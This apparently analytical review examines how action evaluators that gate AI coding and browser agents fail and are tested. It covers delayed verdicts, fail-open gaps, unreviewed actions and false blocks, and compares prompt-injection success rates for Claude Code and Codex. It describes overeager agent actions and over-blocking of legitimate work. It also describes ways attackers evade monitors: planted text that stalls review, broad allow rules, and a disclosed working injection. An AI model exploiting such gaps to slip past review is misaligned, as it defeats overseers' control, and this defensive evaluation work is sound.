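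According to *AgentTrust* (2026), most evaluators in production judge one call at a time. For example, WebGuard, which Zhou and colleagues used in their tests, evaluates each of a browser agent's actions separately and keeps no memory between steps. The evaluators in Claude Code and Codex also judge one action at a time, but their input includes some of the session's history.

*AgentTrust* puts a typical Claude Code session at more than 100,000 tokens, and an evaluator that read all of them before each action would be slow and expensive. The paper's design stores earlier assessments and rereads only what has changed. *DreamGuard* (2026) instead uses a model that maintains a running summary of the session. Before each action, it produces one score for immediate danger and another for accumulated risk, then decides whether to allow the action.

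An evaluator that keeps the history must still decide when to intervene. *DreamGuard* is designed to intervene at the first step that would cause concrete harm if it ran, while raising few alarms in safe sessions. An evaluator that intervenes later would miss the chance to prevent that harm, but one that intervenes much earlier would have to block steps that are harmless in most sessions. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* instead gives the accumulated evidence to the agent itself to influence which action it proposes. This removes the reliance on a separate verdict, but also the independence that a separate evaluator was supposed to provide.

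When harm builds up this way, the records contain a series of approvals that are each defensible. To find the problem, an investigator has to read the approvals together, along with the tool results.

### A dangerous action never sent for review

Software that exempts some actions from review selects them by features such as the tool's name or a file's location. It doesn't take into account why the agent is taking the action, so a dangerous action can be exempt.

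Users can widen these exemptions with their own standing rules. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with the restrictions off. OpenAI warns that broad rules often remove the boundary its reviewer is meant to guard.

Developers can also leave gaps in review. Until version 2.1.236, Claude Code didn't include rules for Monitor, a tool that also runs shell commands, among the broad rules it suspends. If a user had allowed the whole tool, its commands ran unreviewed. Anthropic's documentation records the fix. Claude Code also reuses the classifier's approval of a network connection for later connections to the same place. The approval lapses when new content enters the conversation, which limits the use of old verdicts in changed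 situations.

Harm can also occur without any tool call. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of a planted document that makes an agent write a misleading summary, which a person then acts on. An action evaluator has nothing to review in that case. The stated scope of CaMeL, one of the defences they surveyed, excludes such attacks.

If an action never reaches the evaluator, the evaluator's records contain neither an approval nor a denial of it. Any record of the action would be in the agent's transcript or in the logs of the tools and machines the agent used. An evaluator whose records show no mistakes may not have received the actions that mattered.

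### A harmless action blocked

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says the classifier may allow a risky action if the user's intent is ambiguous or if the classifier lacks context about the user's environment. It may also block harmless actions. Missing context can contribute to either error, and instructing an evaluator to be cautious when unsure makes it block more actions in uncertain cases.

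By default, Claude Code's classifier trusts only the user's working directory and the remote repositories configured when the session began. It treats everything else as external until someone configures it, so it may mistake an upload to the company's own storage server for a data leak. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the classifier doesn't know which services the company trusts. An administrator can fix this by listing them.

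Blocking a harmless action is the most visible of these failures. The user gets a notification, the action appears in a list of recent denials, and the agent changes course or stalls. But a denial doesn't show whether the evaluator was right. At Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included a denial. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but the figure would be the same if many of the denied actions had been harmless. Finding the false-block rate, the share of harmless actions an evaluator stops, requires examining the denied actions.

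Wrongly blocked actions can also weaken security indirectly, because frustrated users write broader rules that move more actions out of review. OpenAI advises companies that see too many routine requests to add narrow exceptions to the sandbox rather than teach the reviewer to approve them.

### A delayed verdict

An agent has to wait for its evaluator before it acts, and a reasoning evaluator has no natural limit on how long it reasons. Zhou and colleagues therefore set two goals for evaluators. Safety requires blocking harmful actions and allowing harmless ones, while bounded availability requires reaching a verdict within a predictable time and cost. An attacker can defeat the second goal without affecting the first, because a correct denial still holds up the agent if it takes ten minutes.

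In 2026, Zhou and colleagues showed that an attacker could greatly delay an evaluator's verdicts by placing text in the content it reads, and that other agents sharing the evaluator had to wait too.

A defender would see slow reviews, higher computing costs and timeouts, possibly with no wrong verdicts in the records. An overloaded server produces much the same signs. Delays that recur across sessions whenever the evaluator reads a particular document or website would point towards an attack, but a team could notice this pattern only if it recorded what the evaluator was reading.

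The finding applies most directly to evaluators that read untrusted content. Withholding that content removes the direct route of attack, but the other routes remain. Zhou and colleagues couldn't inspect the evaluators inside commercial programming agents, so they used an open-source agent for that part of their tests.

### Failing open and failing closed

A time limit stops an evaluator from running indefinitely, but the system then needs a rule for actions that have no verdict. A system fails open if it lets such an action run, and fails closed if it blocks it. The system needs the same rule when the evaluator crashes, loses its connection or returns an answer the software can't read.

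Zhou and colleagues compared failing open with failing closed on a test shopping site, using ten tasks, WebGuard as the evaluator and a limit of 30 seconds per review. When the system failed open, letting actions run if their review timed out, the agent completed six tasks, one more than with no attack. But reviews timed out 17 times. In the checkout task, ten of the agent's eleven steps ran after a timeout, and the agent filled in payment details and submitted the order without review. When the system failed closed, it blocked 34 of 55 actions and the agent completed only three tasks.

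With ten tasks, the gap between five and six successes means little. The unreviewed payment and the 34 blocked actions are more informative because they show the harm each rule can cause. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the attacker wins whichever rule the defender chooses, but the two outcomes are usually not equally harmful. A shopper can retry a blocked purchase later but may not recover money from an unauthorised one. *AgentTrust* recommends stopping the action when the evaluator's model is unavailable. The choice is harder if delay is dangerous, as when an agent is restoring a failed service.

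Claude Code mostly fails closed, though what happens depends on why the verdict is missing. Anthropic's *Error reference* and its permission documentation describe these cases:

| Why there is no verdict | What Claude Code does |
|---|---|
| The classifier's model is overloaded | Withholds approval and tells the agent to wait and try again |
| The software can't read the classifier's answer | Blocks the action |
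| A separate safety check refuses the classifier's request | Blocks the action |
| The session is too long for the classifier to read | Asks the user, or ends the run if no user is present |

Asking the user is a third option between failing open and failing closed, and its value depends on whether the user is present and attentive. Reads, searches and most edits inside the working directory continue in all four cases because they don't need a verdict.

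Some of these failures are hard to see. When Claude Code blocks an action because it can't read the classifier's answer, or because the separate safety check refused the request, it doesn't notify the user or add the action to the list of recent denials. A team that relies on that list will undercount the actions its system blocked.

The original design of OpenAI's reviewer also failed closed. *Add guardian approval MVP*, the change that added the reviewer to the Codex source code, specifies that the reviewer refuses the action if the review times out, fails to start, returns a malformed answer or hits any other error. OpenAI may have changed this since.

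One product can handle a missing verdict differently at different points. Claude Code blocks an individual subagent action if the classifier gives no verdict on it, but fails open at the final review of the subagent's work. If a separate safety check refuses that review, the main agent still gets the results, with a warning attached.

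## How well do evaluators judge actions when tested alone?

The simplest way to test an evaluator is to run it outside the product. Developers collect actions from real sessions or invent them, label each one dangerous or harmless, and give them to the evaluator with the context it would normally receive. They then count the dangerous actions it approves and the harmless ones it blocks. The actions are never carried out, so this component test is safe, uses few resources and is easy to repeat. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, uses the same guardrail in a component test and a live test. The component test scores only the guardrail's verdict on each prepared action, while in the live test a block sends feedback to a running agent, which then proposes something else.

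An evaluator's score depends heavily on the test cases. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, the documentation for a guardrail that developers can add to their agents, reports a test on 1,000 synthetic conversations. With GPT-5 as the judge, the guardrail caught 99.8% of the bad conversations at a false-block rate of 1%. In the published example, a user asks for a meeting with a colleague and the agent also looks up the user's bank accounts. An attacker who could guess the user's task would choose an action less obviously unrelated to it.

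Half of those conversations were bad, but dangerous actions are rare in ordinary work, so even an evaluator with a low false-block rate can block mostly harmless actions. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and an evaluator misses 10% of dangerous actions and blocks 1% of harmless ones. In 10,000 actions, it would block nine dangerous ones and about 100 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten of its blocks would be mistakes.

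### Claude Code's classifier

In March 2026, Anthropic tested its classifier on three sets of actions. It measured false blocks on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' Claude Code sessions. It measured misses on 52 real overeager actions, which an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data outside, many of them disguised.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
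|---|---|---|---|
| Quick first pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes, as deployed | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second pass reviews only the actions that the first has flagged, so adding it can only lower the false-block rate and raise the miss rate. The trade is worthwhile if the second pass cancels the right blocks, and it mostly does. The published rates imply that, of the actions the first pass had flagged, it released about 95% of the harmless ones, 11% of the overeager ones and 4% of the data leaks.

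Anthropic accepted the extra misses because the first pass alone would make the product hard to use. It would block about one harmless call in 12, so an agent doing nothing wrong would reach the limit of 20 blocks per session after about 235 reviewed calls. With both passes, the agent would reach the limit after about 5,000.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier accepted too weak a sign of the user's permission. The first pass leans towards blocking, so it counts doubt about consent against the action. The second reasons at length, which gives it more chances to find a sentence that resembles permission. Anthropic doesn't report which pass made these mistakes, but this difference would help explain why misses rose so much from the first pass to the second. Such mistakes are hard to eliminate because the evaluator also needs the user's words to approve risky actions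 that the user did request.

Anthropic calls the classifier's 17% miss rate "the honest number", and it is more informative than the synthetic result because the overeager actions really happened. But it is based on about nine misses in 52 actions, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 8% to 30%.

The true rate could also be worse than the sample suggests. The 52 cases include only actions that somebody noticed. Anthropic also used them to tune the first pass and to choose what the classifier reads, so they weren't held-out scenarios (test cases the developer hadn't seen while tuning). The 1,000 synthetic leaks leave much less statistical uncertainty (a range of about 4% to 7%), but they cover only the kinds of leak that Anthropic thought to generate.

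The 0.4% false-block rate corresponds to about 40 blocked calls. Anthropic doesn't explain how it determined that those calls were harmless. The rate also comes from one company's employees, so other customers may see more false blocks.

### OpenAI's reviewer

Trębacz and colleagues tested OpenAI's reviewer on real requests to leave the Codex sandbox that users had approved during the company's internal use in March 2026. The reviewer approved 99.1% of them. The other 0.9% would be false blocks if the users had always been right, but users approve almost everything, so some of those refusals may have been correct. Because an evaluator that approved everything would score 100%, the figure is better evidence of how seldom the reviewer interrupts people than of how often it is correct.

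OpenAI tested its reviewer on synthetic dangerous actions because its internal traffic contained too few real ones. The reviewer denied 90.3% of the overeager actions, which covered unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. In the main prompt injection result, it caught 99.3% of attacks, but that figure covers only three kinds: running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data to an outside destination. Across all categories, including destructive deletions and data tampering, it caught 90.2%, according to a footnote.

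Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because it judged them not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. If so, some of the labels were wrong and 90.2% understates the reviewer's accuracy. But excluding categories where the evaluator and the labels disagree tends to raise any score, so 90.2% is the better starting point for a buyer worried about deleted or altered data. OpenAI doesn't publish the number of cases, so readers can't calculate the uncertainty as they can for Anthropic's 52 cases.

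OpenAI reports 96.1% on a harder test called MonitoringBench, where the reviewer succeeds if it would reject at least one action in a session. A rejection counts even if it comes after the damage is done.

OpenAI reports a 9.7% miss rate on overeager actions and Anthropic reports 17%, but OpenAI tested on invented cases and Anthropic on real ones. The choice of cases alone could explain the gap, since Anthropic's classifier missed three times as many real overeager actions as synthetic data leaks.

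### The Apollo Research pilot

Developers tend to write test cases for failures they already expect, which is one reason to have outsiders attack the evaluator. In its pilot, Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Its three datasets covered broad failures, data exfiltration and safety-related threats. Apollo gave Anthropic recommendations and the attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic used them to strengthen the classifier.

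Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had not had access to. According to Anthropic, the new version caught about half of the attacks the previous version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the previous version had caught. The classifier's miss rate across the shared and withheld attacks combined fell from 12% to 7%.

The withheld attacks are good evidence that Anthropic did more than patch the examples it was shown. But the combined 7% miss rate includes attacks Anthropic had studied, and Anthropic doesn't publish the rate for the withheld attacks alone. It also doesn't say how many attacks there were or whether the stronger classifier blocked more harmless actions. It doesn't describe a further round in which Apollo designed attacks against the strengthened version, as an adaptive attacker would. Anthropic warns that 7% isn't the miss rate on real traffic, because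 these attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

### Compared with human approval

An evaluator that misses one in ten dangerous actions may still do better than the person it replaces. Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic investigated this with a controlled study and an analysis of real sessions.

For the controlled study, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding work in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving the dangerous command did not run it, because only the displayed text had changed.

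The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused 6 that it had allowed. Both approved 110. Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this decline, although testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been quicker to click from the start.

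The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the testers had less reason to be careful than a developer would, because they were working on somebody else's project in a test environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them. The classifier's task may also have been easier than usual. A classifier can mistake a user's request for consent to an overeager action because the action usually stems from that request, whereas a command substituted from outside is unrelated to it. The study didn't measure how often the testers or the classifier blocked actions that should have been allowed.

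The analysis of real sessions addresses some of these problems. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Harm at level 7 or above includes deleting rows from a production database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm that severe that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested.

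These people were doing their own work, but they also chose their own approval mode. Developers who approve each action by hand may do so because they work on more fragile systems, which would raise their rate of serious harm regardless of the evaluator. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. If blocked attempts cause a session to be flagged, for example, the auto mode group would contain many sessions where nothing harmful ran, and its percentage would fall. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions or say how often a person agreed with the grading model.

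The evaluator did better than a typical user in both comparisons, but neither shows that it is better than someone who reads every prompt. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Harder cases from independent researchers

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode in April on deliberately ambiguous requests. A typical prompt asks the agent to cancel the user's stale job on a shared computing cluster, where other people have jobs with similar names. The researchers wrote 128 prompts covering jobs, code branches, stored files and running services, and defined in advance which targets each request authorised.

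The classifier reviewed 160 actions. It missed 64 of the 91 dangerous ones (70.3%) and blocked 22 of the 69 harmless ones (31.9%). Ji and colleagues stress that these rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other. Another model labelled the actions, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. Agents retried some blocked commands one at a time, which inflated the count of false blocks.

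The result fits the classifier's design, since it can't read the tool outputs that usually show who owns a job. Ji and colleagues suggest that it judged partly by how sweeping a command looked, so it was more likely to flag a batch deletion than the precise deletion of one wrong item, though differences between the tasks explain some of this. It was also more cautious when the targets were production systems, but without the relevant facts, this caution mostly stopped legitimate work. With unreviewed actions included, false blocks rose from 9% to 35%, while misses fell only from 88% to 75%.

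In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) isolated the same problem with matched pairs of tasks. In each of 102 dangerous tasks, the user asks the agent to run one of the project's own tools, and the tool also deletes or overwrites a file it shouldn't touch. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. An evaluator that reads only the request and the command receives identical input for both, so it can't tell them apart, however strict it is.

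One guardrail model blocked the harmful command in 8.8% of the dangerous tasks and the matching command in 8.8% of their safe twins. When the researchers' own evaluator read the whole dialogue, it blocked far more of the dangerous commands but also 61.8% of the safe ones. The researchers then ran each command in an isolated copy of the project and gave the evaluator a short report of what had changed. With that report, it blocked 84.3% of the dangerous commands and 1.0% of the safe ones. When a model predicted the changes instead, harm fell by about as much, but the evaluator still blocked 61.8% of the safe commands.

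Claude Code's auto mode blocked few commands of either kind, and 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% without an evaluator. This is better evidence about the design than about the product customers use, because Wu and colleagues replaced Anthropic's classifier model with one of OpenAI's and used a Chinese model as the agent. The design does have a gap here, because the classifier doesn't receive tool results, and the code of a tool already in the project would reach the agent as a tool result. The test favours the researchers' own system and included no attacker who adapts to that system.

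### Open guardrail models

Companies that build their own agents often start with a freely available guardrail model. Many of these models are trained to recognise harmful requests and replies in chat, a skill that transfers poorly to prompt injection. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue et al., 2026) tested several models on individual tool calls from recorded sessions. Llama Guard 3 caught 81% of the unsafe calls when the user had asked for something harmful, but only 22% when a planted instruction had caused the call. For Qwen3Guard, the figures were 85% and 2%. In an injection case, the user's request is innocent and the call may look ordinary, so the evaluator has to detect that the call doesn't match the request.

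GPT-4o, a general model, caught every injected call in the same test, but its accuracy was only 56%, which implies that it blocked about 62% of the harmless calls. Accuracy alone can be misleading, because most of the calls were harmless and approving every call would have scored 71.1%. Qwen3Guard scored 70.6% while missing nearly every attack.

Mou and colleagues also trained a guardrail, TS-Guard, which caught 89% of the injected calls and blocked about 7% of the harmless ones. The same model stopped 8.8% of the dangerous commands in Wu and colleagues' matched pairs. The two results are compatible because the harm in the matched pairs wasn't visible in the text, but a buyer who had seen only the developers' figure would have had no reason to expect the lower one.

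The instructions given to a model also seem to matter. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model, on the injection cases from the same benchmark and measured 83% accuracy, whereas Mou and colleagues had measured 44%. The two teams probably prompted it differently. A published score therefore applies to a model with particular instructions, and a company that writes its own should expect a different result. GPT-5.4 reached 94% on those cases, slightly behind the small guardrail that Zheng and colleagues had trained for this task.

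In *TraceSafe*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared 13 general models with 7 specialised guardrails on more than 1,000 recorded examples of tool use, and the general models consistently did better. Performance correlated strongly (0.79) with skill at handling structured data, the format tool calls arrive in. It had almost no correlation with resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its rules, so jailbreak resistance, which vendors often advertise, is a poor guide to how well a model will judge an agent's actions.

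In *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, Mozilla.ai found large differences between detectors that look for injected text. Sentinel caught 82% of the injections in emails but 2% of those in tables, while PIGuard did well on both. The harmless examples came from a different dataset than the attacks, so the detectors could have been responding partly to differences in style. Mozilla.ai also tested whether FlowJudge, a general-purpose judging model, could tell if tool calls were correct. Three runs on identical cases agreed only a little more than chance would predict (a kappa of about 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). FlowJudge wasn't built for this task, but attackers have a reason to try again when an evaluator's verdict changes between runs.

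### Legitimate tool use that looks like an attack

Some research guardrails look for prompt injection by estimating how much outside text influenced an action. But agents are supposed to use outside text. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to transfer money to Alice. If the user doesn't supply Alice's account number, the agent has to look it up, and the number then influences the transfer even though the user chose Alice as the recipient.

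The researchers built 24 cases in which the authorised action stayed the same and only the source of one necessary value changed, from the user's message to a legitimate tool result. They measured influence with two models, and with both, the score moved towards "attack" in all 24 cases. They also tested actions that the user had not authorised, such as sending money to somebody else. Those actions looked more suspicious overall, but on average the harmless change of source moved the score further than the loss of authorisation did.

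No cut-off on the score separated unauthorised actions from harmless ones well. When set to flag no harmless cases, the score caught 25% of the unauthorised actions with one model and 37.5% with the other. AgentWatcher, a guardrail that reasons about the text that influenced an action, did better when that text agreed with the user's request, flagging 21 of 24 unauthorised actions and 4 of 24 authorised ones. When the outside text conflicted with the request, it flagged all 24 unauthorised actions and all 24 authorised ones. An attacker might therefore be able to obstruct the user with just a contradictory sentence, although Ahad and colleagues measured only verdicts in this test, not whether the user's task failed.

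These were small, constructed cases, and none of the guardrails was a commercial product. Evaluators that compare an action with the user's request avoid scoring influence, but they can still approve a payment to the wrong account, as in the refund example.

### The agent and the unreviewed actions

A component test starts with an action that has already been chosen. *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of completed agent sessions, accordingly states that it measures how well models judge the recordings, not how often deployed agents act unsafely. An evaluator's 10% miss rate matters much more if the agent often obeys planted text than if it almost never does. To learn how often its agent obeys, a company must attack the agent and evaluator together, as Trajectory Labs did in an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned.

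The agent's behaviour after a block also affects the outcome. Ahad and colleagues ran a guardrail called AttriGuard with a live agent and conflicting outside text. It blocked 13 unauthorised proposals, and in 12 of those runs the agent then did what the user had authorised. It also wrongly blocked nine authorised proposals, and the agent did not recover from any of these blocks. A test of the guardrail alone would record whether each block was correct, but not what the agent did next.

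Component scores also leave out any action that the product doesn't send for review. In Ji and colleagues' test, 93 of the 253 actions that changed something were edits to project files, which Claude Code allowed without consulting the classifier, and 51 of those edits were dangerous. Including these edits raises the miss rate from 70% to 81%. The test environment made such edits more likely because it kept operational records in project files, which agents edited when they couldn't find the usual command. Some real projects store such records the same way. Wu and colleagues left Codex out of their comparison because most of the harm in their tasks would have occurred inside its default sandbox, where its reviewer doesn't check actions.

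AttriGuard shows how selective review can cancel out the benefit of a good evaluator. It works out what call the agent would have made with less influence from outside text, automatically approves the proposed call if it matches exactly, and can send other calls for closer review. In Ahad and colleagues' matched cases, that review blocked 85% of the unauthorised calls it received and 66% of the authorised ones. But 58% of the unauthorised calls had already passed automatically, compared with 29% of the authorised ones. Overall, AttriGuard blocked 36% of the unauthorised calls and 47% of the authorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

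## What have tests of whole products found, and why do they disagree?

Researchers test a whole product by planting hostile text where the agent will read it, running the agent with its evaluator and settings in place, and recording whether the attacker gets what they wanted. Published results for Claude Code in auto mode range from no successes in 720 attempts to successes in most of 15 attempts. Both results can be right because the testers chose their attacks in very different ways.

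### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to attack the latest public versions of Claude Code and Codex, as of 17 July 2026, with indirect prompt injection. Trajectory Labs used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times, so each model faced 720 attempts in each setting. An attack counted as a success if it would have caused irreversible harm outside a test, such as a leak of sensitive data, financial fraud or a phished password.

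| Product and setting | Model | Successful attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Fable 5, Opus 5, Sonnet 5 | 0 of 720 for each | 0% |
| Claude Code, approval checks off | Latest Claude models | About 2 of 2,160 in total | 0.09% |
| Codex, Auto-review | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 of 720 | 5.83% |
| Codex, Full Access | GPT-5.6 Sol | 137 of 720 | 19.03% |

Anthropic publishes the rates. The counts follow from them, assuming that the 0.09% average covers the same three Claude models.

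Anthropic paid for this evaluation and published it in the post that announced auto mode as the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. Keeping the scenarios from Anthropic prevented the company from tuning its product to them, which is the most obvious risk in a sponsored test. But the 72 scenarios may still not have been the right ones to test.

Trajectory Labs optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that isn't in the results. This could bias the comparison in either direction. Attacks developed on one Claude model may transfer better to other Claude models than to OpenAI's, which would make Claude Code look worse. But Anthropic may have trained its later models to resist whatever worked on the earlier ones, which would make Claude Code look better. In either case, the zero comes from attacks that nobody had adjusted to the models and the evaluator under test.

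Trajectory Labs also tested both products with a browser integration it built itself. This made the comparison more even, but it left out the safeguards in the Chrome extensions that OpenAI and Anthropic supply. Anthropic says the results measure the underlying model better than they measure all the safeguards a deployment might have. The omission matters most for OpenAI, whose models did worse on browser tasks.

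The Codex result may also be out of date. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review about a week before Anthropic published, and Anthropic acknowledges that the update could change the results. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the agents finished the user's task while under attack. An agent that gives up whenever a page looks odd would have a very low attack success rate, even if it left many tasks unfinished.

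### With the evaluator switched off

The 0.09% figure is the most useful one for judging the evaluator. It comes from running Claude Code without an evaluator or approval prompts, when about two of 2,160 attacks succeeded. Auto mode therefore had only about two attacks left to stop, and a fall from two to none could easily be luck. The comparison mostly shows that these agents seldom obeyed these attacks even without an evaluator, though Anthropic offers it as an illustration of what layered defences add.

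The classifier can only miss an attack if the agent acts on it, so the result of zero is compatible with the classifier's miss rates when tested alone. Those were 17% on Anthropic's overeager actions and 70% on the deliberately ambiguous actions that Ji and colleagues wrote.

The comparison is more informative for Codex, because GPT-5.6 Sol obeyed the planted text more often. Attacks succeeded 137 times in Full Access and 42 times with Auto-review, a fall of about 69%. Full Access also removes the sandbox, so the sandbox may account for some of that fall. The published rates don't separate attacks that the reviewer approved from attacks whose actions never reached it. OpenAI would need that breakdown to fix the remaining 42, since it would have to improve the reviewer to prevent mistaken approvals and tighten the settings to prevent unreviewed actions.

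### A working attack on the same product

At a conference in July, before the results came out, Cat Wu of Anthropic told the programmer Simon Willison that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack". When Anthropic published the evaluation, Willison wrote that he would love to believe it but wanted more independent confirmation. He doubted that any version of auto mode could stop one particular attack, made through a malicious third-party software package.

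Later in August, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger disclosed that a website could get Claude Code, running Opus 5 in auto mode, to execute an attacker's code in 60% to 80% of a small number of runs. Anthropic told him that the product was working as designed. In his paraphrase, the company described auto mode as a convenience that uses a best-effort classifier and does not guarantee security. This description is much more modest than Wu's, and security teams should base their plans on it because Anthropic reportedly gave it in response to a working attack.

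Rehberger's result is compatible with the Trajectory Labs evaluation. Testing a fixed set of attacks estimates the average success rate over similar scenarios, while a demonstration shows that at least one attack path works. A product can have a very low average success rate and still have a path that works reliably.

Suppose an attack succeeds 70% of the time in one scenario out of every 200 and never in the other 199. The average success rate is then 0.35%. A tester who draws 72 scenarios at random has about a 70% chance of missing every vulnerable one, and would report zero successes without having done anything wrong. But an attacker who finds a vulnerable scenario can keep using it, instead of drawing at random, until somebody fixes it.

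Demonstrations have their own bias, because researchers publish the attacks that worked. The 60% to 80% success rate is for a finished attack and leaves out any designs that failed. Rehberger called his results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive", which seems right. His figures are good evidence of what a skilled attacker targeting Claude Code can do, but little evidence of what happens when it reads an ordinary hostile page.

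### How much does zero in 720 rule out?

No finite test can show that a success rate is exactly zero. It can show that the rate is probably below some limit, and the arithmetic is short. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

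*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is roughly 3/*n*

For 720 attempts this gives about 0.4%. If the true rate were higher, the chance that all 720 attempts would fail would be less than one in twenty.

That bound assumes the runs are independent, but ten runs of one scenario share the same task and agent, and differ mainly in the randomness of the model's output. If an agent that resists a scenario once always resists it, the other nine runs add no evidence. The test then has 72 independent results instead of 720, and the bound rises to about 4%.

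The test is probably equivalent to somewhere between 72 and 720 independent attempts. Its effective sample size is 720 / (1 + 9*r*), where *r* is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. This gives 720 attempts at *r* = 0, 72 at *r* = 1, and about 131 at *r* = 0.5, where the bound is about 2.3%. The auto mode results can't be used to estimate *r*, because every run ended the same way. The cautious choice is therefore the bound at *r* = 1, about 4%, which is ten times the bound for 720 independent attempts.

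The meaning of the Codex figure also depends on how the successes cluster. The 42 successes could have come from as few as five scenarios in which the attack nearly always worked, or from 42 scenarios in which it worked once in ten runs. If they came from five, an attacker who found one of those scenarios would have a reliable attack, and OpenAI would have five specific problems to fix. If they came from 42, each attack would rarely work, but the weakness would be widespread and much harder to fix.

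The comparison between the two products also depends on how the successes are spread across scenarios. If five scenarios account for all 42 successes, Codex did worse on five scenarios out of 72 and the products tied on the rest. Five differences would all point the same way by luck about one time in 16, so this result would be only suggestive. If the successes were spread over dozens of scenarios, luck would be very unlikely to explain the difference.

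Rehberger's numbers are far less precise. He ran three variants five times each, so rates of 60% to 80% mean three or four successes per variant. Three successes in five are compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 95%. Pooling the variants, which assumes they share one rate, gives 10 or 11 successes in 15 and a range of roughly 40% to 90%. This imprecision matters less than it would in a survey, because one success shows that the attack can work, and even a 15% rate would be a serious problem for anyone whose agent visited that site.

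None of these ranges accounts for the choice of scenarios. The 4% bound applies only to the kinds of scenario that Trajectory Labs selected, and running the same 72 scenarios more times wouldn't extend it to other kinds of attack. Buyers who run their own tests need to decide how many scenarios to write and how often to run each one.

### When the attacker can try again

A single-attempt success rate understates the danger from an attacker who can try many times. Narisetty and colleagues cite figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, from a test of indirect prompt injection by the security firm Gray Swan. The figures are out of date as a description of Claude, but they show the pattern clearly. The last column shows the success rates that would result if each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success.

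| Attempts allowed | Attack success rate | Expected if every attempt were alike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

The simple calculation is close to the measured curve for the first ten attempts. After that the measured curve flattens, which suggests that the scenarios differed a great deal. In some, the attacker succeeded quickly, while in more than a third, all 100 attempts failed. Neither a single average nor the assumption that a persistent attacker always succeeds eventually accounts for this variation.

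Even a true success rate of 0.4% per attempt, the highest rate consistent with zero successes in 720 attempts on the generous assumption, would give an attacker about a one-in-three chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. Real attackers can easily make 100 attempts without returning to the same victim, because many people's agents will read text planted on a popular website or in a widely used code library. The limits on repeated denials in Claude Code and Codex don't help much here, since they count blocks within one session or turn and the count starts from zero for each new victim.

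Results can also look further apart than they are because they count different numbers of attempts. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases on another Gray Swan benchmark when they had 15 attempts. That is compatible with the zero successes in 720 attempts. If attempts were independent, 2.0% within 15 attempts would correspond to about 0.13% per attempt, or roughly one success in 740. At that rate, there would be no successes in 720 attempts nearly four times in ten. Attempts are not really independent, though, and the benchmarks differ in other ways.

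Published rates can also be percentages of different things. In a test of Opus 4.5 in a browser, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 100 attempts in each environment and reported the share of all attacks that succeeded. If two of the 100 attempts in an environment succeed, the success rate by attack is 2%, but a count by environment would record a win for the attacker. The 63.0% for the same model seems to be the second kind of count, in which case it isn't directly comparable with the browser result.

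That browser test does show that safeguards can help. Attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with Anthropic's older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. For Sonnet 4.5, which was easier to attack, the rates were 13.8%, 10.8% and 1.9%. Each figure is based on 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so the drop with the improved safeguards is far too large to be chance. The attacker got past the model often enough for the safeguards' effect to be measurable, unlike when Trajectory Labs attacked the newer Claude models.

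### Attacks that adjust to the defence

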